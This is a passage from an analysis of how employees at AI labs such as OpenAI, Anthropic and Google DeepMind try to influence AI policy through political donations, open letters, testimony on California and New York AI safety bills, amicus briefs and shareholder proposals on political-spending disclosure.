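Employees who can't reduce their company's political spending can still donate their own money to opposing groups. By mid-2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given more than $4 million to candidates and super PACs that favour stricter AI rules. OpenAI's president donated to the other side, while Anthropic's chief executive donated to the same side as these employees.

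An employee can donate without a manager's approval or colleagues' participation, and California's protection for political activity probably covers a personal donation better than it covers a letter to management. However, a manager can usually find the donation in the recipient's filings.

### What each kind of gift buys

One person may give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, but may give any amount to a super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains why campaigns prefer the capped donations, known as hard money. The candidate controls this money and can spend it on staff, rallies or whichever message works best. A super PAC can't coordinate with the campaign, so it has to guess what would help, and it spends part of its money on its own salaries. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist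 who has worked for both, told Transformer that an outside group's mistake can also hurt a candidate who had no control over it.

Suppose Mina, the engineer at the made-up lab Harrow, has $49,000 to give. She could give the maximum to seven candidates, or give everything to a super PAC that backs one of them. The super PAC makes sense only if she cares far more about that one race than the other six. A colleague with $5,000 could give it all to one candidate's campaign, which would usually do more good than giving it to a super PAC.

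Most donors at the labs gave to campaigns. By the end of March 2026, filings listed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. The median Anthropic donation was $3,500. These figures rely on the employer each donor lists, which can be out of date. Transformer found $17,500 in donations that listed OpenAI as the employer of someone who had moved to Anthropic in 2024.

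### OpenAI staff against their president

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, launched on 18 June 2026. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, run it with money from tech workers, unions and parents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections. Its filing showed only $741,778 in receipts through June, so much of the $5 million had probably been pledged but not yet received.

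By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, according to Fearn. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC set up to support Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Some colleagues gave directly to Bores or to Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
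|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 |
| Cerón Uribe | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener's campaign | $93,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |

The employees' gifts in the table total about $594,000, so the Brockmans gave roughly $42 for every dollar from staff. Cerón Uribe alone gave at least two-thirds of the staff money. Fearn puts Cerón Uribe's total at $428,000, including $14,000 to Wiener. The Wiener amount is twice the normal cap for one candidate, so one gift may appear twice in the records.

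Guardrails raised another $1.65 million by mid-October, and its first general-election advertisements opposed candidates whom LTF had backed. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in California. This is a small amount compared with LTF's funds but a substantial one for three House races.

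### Did the job titles matter more than the sums?

Fearn suggested that the donors' job titles might matter more than the amounts they gave. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told her that the people with the best view of AI's risks were worried. Cerón Uribe, who had spent four years researching ways to reduce the harm AI does to society, told WIRED he feared this research would go to waste without rules to hold companies accountable. If LTF accuses a candidate of not understanding the technology, the candidate can point to donors like him. The donors' jobs also explain why $215,000 from seven people received national press coverage.

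The donations may have mattered inside OpenAI too. Zhao Li, who studied donors to corporate PACs, told Mission Local that these employees have "talent that's hard to replace". Unlike clicking "agree" on a Slack post, which costs nothing, giving away $200,000 shows management that an objection is serious and that the person making it can probably afford to leave.

On the other hand, voters see advertisements, not FEC filings, and an advertisement costs the same whoever pays for it. The seven donors make up less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's staff. Those whose jobs are known mostly work on safety, so their concern about it is unsurprising, and their donations are weak evidence of what the other 4,500 employees think. Revanur herself suggested that the donations could show that employees feel free to oppose their leaders openly, an interpretation OpenAI might welcome.

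The money also mattered more to Guardrails than the argument for titles implies. Cerón Uribe's $200,000 was 27 percent of what the group reported raising through June. A super PAC less than two weeks old can use that to hire people and book airtime. Guardrails needed the money, though his title probably did more to get the story into the press.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's staff gave much more, and to the side their employer already supported. Five of them, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gave a total of $2.2 million to Public First PAC, more than twice Dario Amodei's $1 million. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. Mission Local also counted 45 Anthropic employees who gave Bores's campaign a total of $254,000.

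Employees' donations could pay for election campaigns, while Anthropic says its own $40 million can't. Axios found that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was backing Bores. Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million more from Public First Action, whose donors are mostly undisclosed. Employees therefore supplied a good part of the traceable money, but probably a small part of the total.

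Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races over the two years, including $250,000 that one software engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave to Public First. Google hasn't publicly backed that group, so her gift didn't reinforce a company position as the Anthropic gifts did. At all three labs, a handful of people gave most of the money, so the number of staff who gave to campaigns is a better guide than the dollar totals to how widely colleagues share the donors' views.

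Critics see the Anthropic money as another attempt by the industry to buy favourable rules. Citation Needed notes the suspicion that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its business, and Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires. The argument is plausible because a company that already publishes safety reports has less to change when the law requires them, while a rival that doesn't may have to slow down. Anthropic's employees would also benefit because they own shares.

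A spokesperson told Transformer that employees donate "as private citizens" and that Anthropic has long supported policies that manage AI's risks. This addresses the charge that the company directs the donations, but not the charge that everyone involved stands to profit. A better answer to the second charge is that laws like New York's RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, though neither answer establishes what motivates the donors.

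The OpenAI employees who donated are much harder to accuse of this, because they gave money to elect people who would regulate their own employer. Guardrails also has no large corporate donors, Thomas told WIRED.

### The Bores primary

Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act in New York's state assembly, then ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. LTF made him one of its first targets, largely because he had wanted the act to be tougher. LTF says it supports federal rules, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework".

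Brad Carson, the head of Public First Action, told CNBC that he could accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were comprehensive. The two sides' stated positions therefore differ mainly over how strong a national law must be before it replaces state laws. Some people doubt that LTF wants a strong law, given the candidates it supports. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Chinese-language summary of a Reuters report, notes that one of those candidates, Andy Barr of Kentucky, wants Congress to stop states from making or enforcing AI rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails said that some industry leaders may endorse regulation in public because voters like it, while funding candidates who oppose it.

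Published totals for the race vary widely, partly because reporters counted on different dates. In early June, Transformer reported $4.17 million spent against Bores and $5.50 million for him. On primary day, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported over $7 million against him and $10 million for him. Three days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported $8 million against him and $19 million for him.

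Later figures for pro-Bores spending differ because some include only Public First's network and others include every group supporting him. Bot Mutiny cites The Intercept's count of $21.3 million from the two main networks combined. Subtracting LTF's $8.2 million leaves $13.1 million for Public First, close to what Jobs and Democracy PAC received from its affiliates that spring.

| Group | Position on Bores | Spending |
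|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | Against | $8.2 million |
| Public First's network | For | About $13.1 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | Nearly $0.3 million |
| Unexplained remainder of the $19 million | For | About $3 million |

The remainder may come from smaller groups. It would shrink to about $1 million if Public First spent $15 million, as *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported. On either figure, Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as LTF. Two lab employees, Ziegler and Cerón Uribe, together gave one of these groups, Dream NYC, an amount equal to 40 percent of its spending.

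Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so LTF can't claim much credit for the result. On election night Lasher told both AI camps that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin reported.

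If LTF wanted to keep a supporter of strict rules out of that seat, it failed. But Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a tech trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state may have learned that writing an AI bill without the industry's input could bring $8 million in attack ads, but also $19 million in help. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

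### The November results

Both networks did very well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of LTF's 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to face theirs, while Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. These records mean little, because the groups mostly backed favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won races they would have won anyway, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

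The general election on 3 November went badly for LTF. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that LTF spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

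Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including Public First's. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centres helped them. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A swing that large would have defeated many of LTF's Republicans even if nobody at OpenAI had donated to the other side.

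Across the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Did any employer change course?

Brockman is the only executive at the three labs known to have changed his giving, and the dates make it unlikely that the Guardrails donors caused the change. Guardrails launched a week after he told staff he had no plans to give LTF more, and the press reported its OpenAI donors in July. He could have heard about their plans privately, but nobody has said that he did.

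Earlier donations are a more plausible influence. OpenAI staff were already donating to campaigns by the end of March, and Transformer wrote about it in May, while Brockman was still deciding. The donations would have shown him that some colleagues felt strongly enough to spend money on the issue. But the published parts of his message don't mention anyone else's donations, and the arguments on Slack and in meetings are enough to explain his decision.

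Hashim and Irwin claim more broadly that Brockman and Chris Lehane underestimated how much money AI safety supporters would raise against LTF, some of it from OpenAI and Anthropic employees. If that opposition helped persuade Altman that political money wasn't working, the donors had some indirect influence on him, but he could equally have reached that view from the polls. The investor Ron Conway regretted giving to LTF's affiliates, according to his aide Jay Carney, but Conway doesn't employ any of these donors.

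Anthropic employees' donations matched the company's position, so they gave it no reason to change. Anthropic made its second gift to Public First Action a few days after filings showed the employees' gifts, but it had supported the group since February. The donations would show whether employees can influence the company only if Anthropic's position moved away from theirs and they kept giving. Google has not changed its position since the DeepMind employees' gifts.

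No change can be credited to the donations, so there is little to say about whether any change lasted. Replacement money still matters, because funding the other side doesn't reduce the funds on the employer's side. LTF will still have its $20 million for the 2028 elections. Its attack on Bores drew new donors to his side, and large gifts from lab employees could likewise prompt LTF's supporters to give more, though there was no sign of that by the end of September.

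An employer also can't tell from a donation to a rival group what the donor wants it to do. Cerón Uribe named Brockman when he explained his donation to Guardrails, so Brockman could at least learn why a colleague was funding a rival group. A donor who wants something specific, such as a public promise not to give to LTF in 2028, still has to ask for it.

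## Addressing lawmakers and courts directly

Employees can write to current lawmakers instead of donating to elect friendlier ones. AI companies often tell lawmakers that a bill is unworkable, and lawmakers have trouble checking this because the companies employ most of the engineers. Staff who disagree can tell lawmakers that the engineers are divided. This can work even if the company keeps lobbying, because the employees only need to persuade the legislator, governor, attorney general or judge who makes the decision.

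The value of such a statement depends partly on who signs it. Current employees are more believable because they know what the company is doing now and could lose their jobs, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can say. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and the company can call them disgruntled or point out that they now work for a competitor.

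An employee who tells lawmakers or a court that the company skipped its own safety review is giving evidence that only someone who was there can provide. Doing so is far more likely to get the employee fired than offering an opinion any expert could give, such as that a bill is reasonable.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the press exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and that confidentiality agreements silenced the few people who could otherwise inform them. Whistleblower laws offered little help, because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and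 many of the risks were still legal.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

The signatories made four demands, addressed to AI companies and not to legislators. California lawmakers have since granted parts of the first two.

| Demand | Position in California by late 2026 |
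|---|---|
| No agreements banning criticism about risks, and no withholding of earned equity as punishment | SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, voids terms that block the reports it protects |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but no channel to an independent body |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, with trade secrets protected | No general right |
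| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other channels fail | No general right |

OpenAI told FOX Business that it agreed with the letter on the need for government involvement (*OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*). It later said that its whistleblower policy already protected employees who took concerns to government agencies. That statement did not mention independent experts, who were part of the letter's second demand. Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal in 2026 involved METR, an independent expert body.

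### How the letter changed SB 1047

The letter reached legislators at a useful time, after the California Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32–1. Scott Wiener, a state senator, had introduced the bill that February. It covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test each model and be able to shut it down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage.

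Two weeks after the letter, the bill went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens by quoting the letter's first three paragraphs. That version of the bill protected employees who told the state attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's rules, but not those who reported a danger that broke no rule, which was the gap the signatories had complained about. According to the analysis, Wiener had agreed to expand the protection. By August, the bill would have let employees report any model capable of causing critical harm, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) described.

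The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders said that punitive non-disclosure agreements had kept them from speaking out. Her explanation and an amendment that matches the complaint are good evidence that insiders influenced the text. The letter's separate effect is harder to judge. Vox had reported on OpenAI's exit agreements a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI had just disbanded a safety team, so Bauer-Kahan might have acted without the letter.

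The companies barely resisted the bill's whistleblower provisions. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on the provisions when The Markup asked. A company that publicly opposes protecting its own staff invites questions about what they might reveal. Employees probably have the best chance of changing a bill when their employer would be embarrassed to argue against them.

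### Answering OpenAI's lobbying with inside evidence

OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 on 21 August. In its *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Jason Kwon told Wiener that Congress and federal agencies should handle AI risks that affect national security. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI and signed the June letter, replied two days later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company couldn't escape it by moving away. They said OpenAI had made a similar threat about the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. They also doubted that Congress would pass a meaningful law, and noted that if it did, the federal law could override California's.

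Most of that required no inside knowledge, but the two men also wrote that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in breach of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that Microsoft had released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users there in 2022 without approval. Many of the bill's requirements resembled promises that OpenAI had already made voluntarily, so an example of the company failing to follow its own procedures gave legislators a reason to make such promises enforceable.

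### The September statement and the veto

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to decide whether to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it on 9 September. They wrote that powerful models might soon pose severe risks, including easier access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks.

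Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the total at 113 signatories and quoted a San Francisco Standard breakdown in which 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 signatures were the most informative. Anthropic had already said that the amended bill was probably worth having, so Newsom could learn little from its employees' signatures that he couldn't learn from the company. The 15 OpenAI employees contradicted a letter that their employer had sent 19 days earlier.

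Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he did not mention the employees but accepted much of what they had said. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted developers to adopt safety protocols. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, while smaller models might be just as dangerous.

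The employees' short statement didn't address that complaint. People who train models were well placed to explain whether training cost is a sensible guide to danger, and a page on that question might have been more useful to Newsom than another fifty signatures. It might still have failed to persuade him, because the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and the US Chamber of Commerce, and a governor has more reason to worry about them than about 15 people at OpenAI. OpenAI still opposed the bill when Newsom vetoed it, so the statement had no visible effect on the company's lobbying.

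### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, the provision that insiders had influenced reappeared in Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the committee had received no timely opposition by its April 2025 hearing. The bill's sponsors made almost the same case as the Right to Warn signatories. They wrote that researchers would probably be the first to know of a danger, that their contracts might keep them quiet, and that the danger might not be illegal in a nearly unregulated industry.

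Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Koji Flynn-Do, whose Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, told CalMatters that he welcomed the draft report's focus on safety protocols and testing, and he also mentioned the lab employees' call for whistleblower protections. After the final report came out in June, Wiener added duties for the companies to the bill, and trade associations began to object.

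To meet their objections, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators also narrowed the whistleblower protections, for example by excluding contractors. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

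New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that made it similar to SB 53.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 text | SB 53 | RAISE Act after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test models and withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
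| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's development cost, or 30 percent for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Asked for companies that follow federal or European rules to count as compliant | Supported |
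| Anthropic's position | Supported after amendments | Supported | Supported |

New York may have had less need for a whistleblower clause because its labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. There is no evidence of lab employees influencing the RAISE Act's text that is as clear as Bauer-Kahan's statement.

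### Did the companies lobby differently?

OpenAI's position softened between 2024 and the end of 2025, but the bills also became much weaker. Under the June text of SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to develop could have brought a $10 million fine, ten times the maximum under SB 53. OpenAI could therefore have opposed the first bill and accepted the later ones without changing its views. Employees can claim some credit for one part of California's law, but they have a much weaker claim to having changed OpenAI's lobbying.

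Trade associations also continued the opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as an opponent of SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. If employees embarrass a company into silence, it can let these groups argue for it, so staff who write to a legislator could name the associations their employer belongs to and say where they disagree with those groups.

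Congress could still undo what employees won in California by overriding state AI laws, as OpenAI's 2024 letter in effect asked it to. Supporters of an override failed to attach one to the annual defence bill in late 2025, and President Trump then turned to an executive order. Lab staff now have better evidence than they had in 2024, because their employers have been complying with SB 53 since January 2026. An engineer who helps write the required reports could tell Congress how long they take and whether they have delayed a launch. She would be safest relying on published reports, since SB 53 may not protect what she tells a member of Congress.

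Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois representative behind that state's law, went further in 2026 and called on AI companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models, with independent verification. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* ties the proposal to new reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Because the legislators were reacting to a detailed account of one incident, employees who can lawfully help investigators produce such an account may influence lawmakers without endorsing a bill.

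### Former staff and OpenAI's nonprofit

Employees can also address courts, where a judge may care more than a legislator about what a company promised. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that later set up a for-profit business under its control. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept an amicus brief, a filing from outsiders to inform the court. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them. They opposed OpenAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), they argued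 that removing the nonprofit's control would betray employees who had joined and donors who had given because of that control. They could describe from their own experience the promises that had persuaded them to join, which Musk's lawyers could not.

The brief had a weakness as a pressure tactic because Musk runs a rival AI company. The former employees had their own reasons for supporting his case, but OpenAI could present them as helping a competitor. The judge had refused in March to halt the restructuring while the case continued. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, long after OpenAI had changed its plan.

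Later that April, a group that included former employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit under charity law. They argued that the plan would "violate the special fiduciary duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries", Fortune reported. The attorneys general were a better audience because they could go to court themselves to stop the restructuring, and neither was competing with OpenAI.

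On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The attorneys general probably had the most influence, since their opposition could have kept the restructuring in court for years. The former employees gave them arguments and some firsthand testimony, but OpenAI didn't cite the former employees as a reason, and charities and campaigners were making similar arguments.

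Both attorneys general let OpenAI's revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit appoints the board of the new for-profit company, so it retains formal control. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits. The dispute was about who controls OpenAI, and it led to no known change in the company's lobbying.

### The brief supporting Anthropic

In March 2026, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief in Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. They signed as individuals and argued that if the government was unhappy with Anthropic's terms, it could have ended the contract and bought AI elsewhere. They feared that punishing Anthropic would make others in the industry less willing to speak openly about AI's risks.

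On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic's lawyers had also made the free-speech argument, so the judge could well have ruled the same way without the brief. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it reviewed the case.

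The signatories of the brief told a court what they thought of the government's conduct but asked nothing of their employers. OpenAI already had its Pentagon contract by then, and Google signed one the following month despite Pentagon officials' worries about the brief.

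## Shareholder proposals on political disclosure

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so they can appeal to the other owners as well as to lawmakers and judges. At a public company, they can file a shareholder proposal, a request that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. The result is usually non-binding, so the board may ignore even a majority vote. Rule 14a-8, a US securities rule from 1942, requires public companies to print qualifying proposals in their proxy statement, the voting material they send to all voting shareholders. Under the rule, an engineer with $2,000 of stock has access to the same ballot as a pension fund. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, proposed abolishing it.

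### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

To file a proposal, an employee must have held voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. She can't add her colleagues' shares to her own to reach a threshold, and she must keep the shares until the meeting. Stock the company has promised but not yet delivered doesn't count.

Google DeepMind's staff face an extra obstacle because Alphabet, Google's parent, pays employees in Class C shares, which carry no votes. A researcher with a million dollars of Class C stock can't use it to file a shareholder proposal. She would have to buy $25,000 of Class A shares and hold them for a year, or buy $2,000 worth and hold them for three years.

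Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. The company must normally receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. For a company that meets in late May or June, the deadline is usually around December. If the filing has a procedural fault, such as missing proof of ownership, the company has 14 days to notify the employee, who then has 14 days to fix it.

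An employee who files a proposal must also offer times to talk to the company within a month of filing. Many proposals end in those talks, when the company agrees to part of the request and she withdraws the proposal before a vote. This can suit both sides, but she should get the promise in writing, with a date and a list of what the company will publish. If the company backs out after the filing deadline, she'll have to wait until the next year to file again.

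A company can also try to leave the proposal out of its proxy statement by arguing, among other grounds, that it concerns ordinary business, pursues a personal grievance, or asks for something the company has already largely done. Employees are more vulnerable to the first two arguments than most shareholders are. A proposal to stop lobbying against one bill looks like an attempt to manage the business, and a company in a dispute with its staff may call almost anything they file a grievance. A request for a report on political spending is safer. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026) explains that a company must still send the SEC its reasons for excluding a proposal at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, with a copy to the shareholder.

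If the proposal reaches the ballot, the board usually recommends voting against it. The employee or her representative must then present it at the meeting, or the company can exclude her proposals for the next two years. A losing proposal can return to the ballot if it got at least 5 percent of the vote on its first vote in five years, 15 percent on its second, or 25 percent on any later one. Below those levels, the company can keep the subject off the ballot for three years.

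### What the standard proposal asks for

Few employees would need to write their own proposal text, because the Center for Political Accountability (CPA), a nonprofit that campaigns for companies to disclose their political spending, supplies investors with a model. In the usual version, shareholders ask the company for a report, updated twice a year, on its policies for election spending, every recipient and amount, and the job titles of the people who made the decisions. The report would also cover indirect payments, such as those made through trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups.

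Investors can support the proposal without asking the company to stop spending. This probably helps it win votes, since an investor who likes the company's candidates may still want to know how much the company spends on them. Meta's gifts to super PACs already appear in election filings, so most of the new information would be about payments to groups that don't name their donors.

The proposal covers only the company's money. Even if OpenAI were public and adopted it in full, the company's disclosure report wouldn't list Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to Leading the Future, because he gave it personally.

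The usual text also excludes lobbying, which investors cover with separate proposals. A payment for public education about AI could therefore fall outside both kinds of proposal. Anthropic, for example, could argue that its gifts to Public First Action do. Employees who want to see the terms of such gifts should ask for disclosure of all payments to 501(c)(4) groups, whatever their stated purpose.

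### How the proposals have done

The CPA's partners filed the model proposal at 29 companies in 2026. According to *2026 Proxy Season* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2026), ten companies agreed to adopt some or all of it, and six excluded it. Twelve proposals went to a vote and received an average of 31.7 percent support. Seven received above-average support, and support exceeded 42.5 percent at four companies.

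*Political Spending Proposals Continue to Draw Meaningful Shareholder Support* (Morrison, 2026) reports average support of 41.4 percent in 2025, with five proposals winning majorities. The two averages cover different sets of companies, so the ten-point drop may overstate the decline in investor support. Support for lobbying disclosure proposals varied in 2026, with 37.7 percent at Goldman Sachs and 14.9 percent at the drug company Eli Lilly.

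Political spending and lobbying were also the most common subject in *Proxy Preview 2026* (2026), the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow's annual review of environmental, social and governance proposals, accounting for 45 of 184 proposals. The total number of proposals had fallen 47 percent in a year, partly because investors and companies were doing more of their bargaining in private.

The ten agreements are probably more encouraging for an employee than the average vote. About a third of the companies that received the proposal made concessions without a vote, even though the vote would not have been binding.

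The CPA also runs an annual index of political disclosure with the University of Pennsylvania's Zicklin Center. In 2025, 391 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed or banned at least one type of political spending, up from 243 in 2015. Boards at 328 of them oversaw such spending, up from 214. Carroll and colleagues credit shareholders with some of this, because investors had recently approached roughly half or more of each year's most improved companies. But the CPA is judging its own campaign, and investors tend to approach companies with poor disclosure, which have the most room to improve. A company can also raise its score without reducing its political spending.

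The large technology companies have faced lobbying proposals for years. One at Amazon won about 47 percent of the vote in 2022. At Microsoft in 2021, about 38 percent supported a report on whether the company's lobbying matched its stated policies, which is very close to what staff at frontier labs have been asking for. Lobbying proposals at Alphabet and Meta have generally won about a fifth of the vote or less. Nvidia, like Amazon and Microsoft, gives each share one vote, so its outside investors could pass such a proposal.

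Shareholder proposals about AI have won much less support than those on political disclosure. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026. Staff who want a respectable vote would do better with a familiar disclosure request than with a new one about AI.

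### How founders' votes hide support

The low figures at Alphabet and Meta are misleading because their founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Suppose Harrow, the made-up lab, has gone public, and its founders cast 600 of the 1,000 votes at its annual meeting. An engineer's proposal on political spending gets 200 votes, and Harrow announces that it failed with 20 percent. The founders cast all their votes against it, so it won half of the 400 votes cast by other shareholders.

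The calculation is

support among other shareholders = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of votes)

It works for real companies if the founders vote all their shares against the proposal. The last column below shows the result using figures from Glass Lewis.

| Proposal in 2026 | Founders' share of votes | Reported support | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, one vote per share | 60.8% | 26.5% | 68% |
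| Alphabet, one vote per share | 52.9% | 31.2% | 66% |
| Meta, report on AI training data | 60.8% | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet, report on AI training data | 52.9% | 12.3% | 26% |

The true figures in the last column are probably a little higher, because some outside shareholders don't vote, which makes the founders' share of the votes cast even larger. Meta's shareholders also voted on a proposal for the company to publish results by class of share, which would remove the need to estimate.

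Founders' votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. A proposal at Meta needs support from about 64 percent of the other shareholders to reach the 25 percent required to return after a third vote. If half of them supported it every year, it would get just under 20 percent, which is enough to return after a second vote but not after a third.

No proposal can pass at Meta without Mark Zuckerberg's support. Employees there can still use a vote to show him that investors agree with them, which may matter more to him than another petition.

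### Amazon's employees file as shareholders

The best precedent for employees is a climate campaign at Amazon that used a shareholder proposal to reach the board. In late 2018, more than a dozen current and former employees filed the proposal using stock they had earned at work. They asked Amazon to report on how it would reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and manage the risks of climate change.

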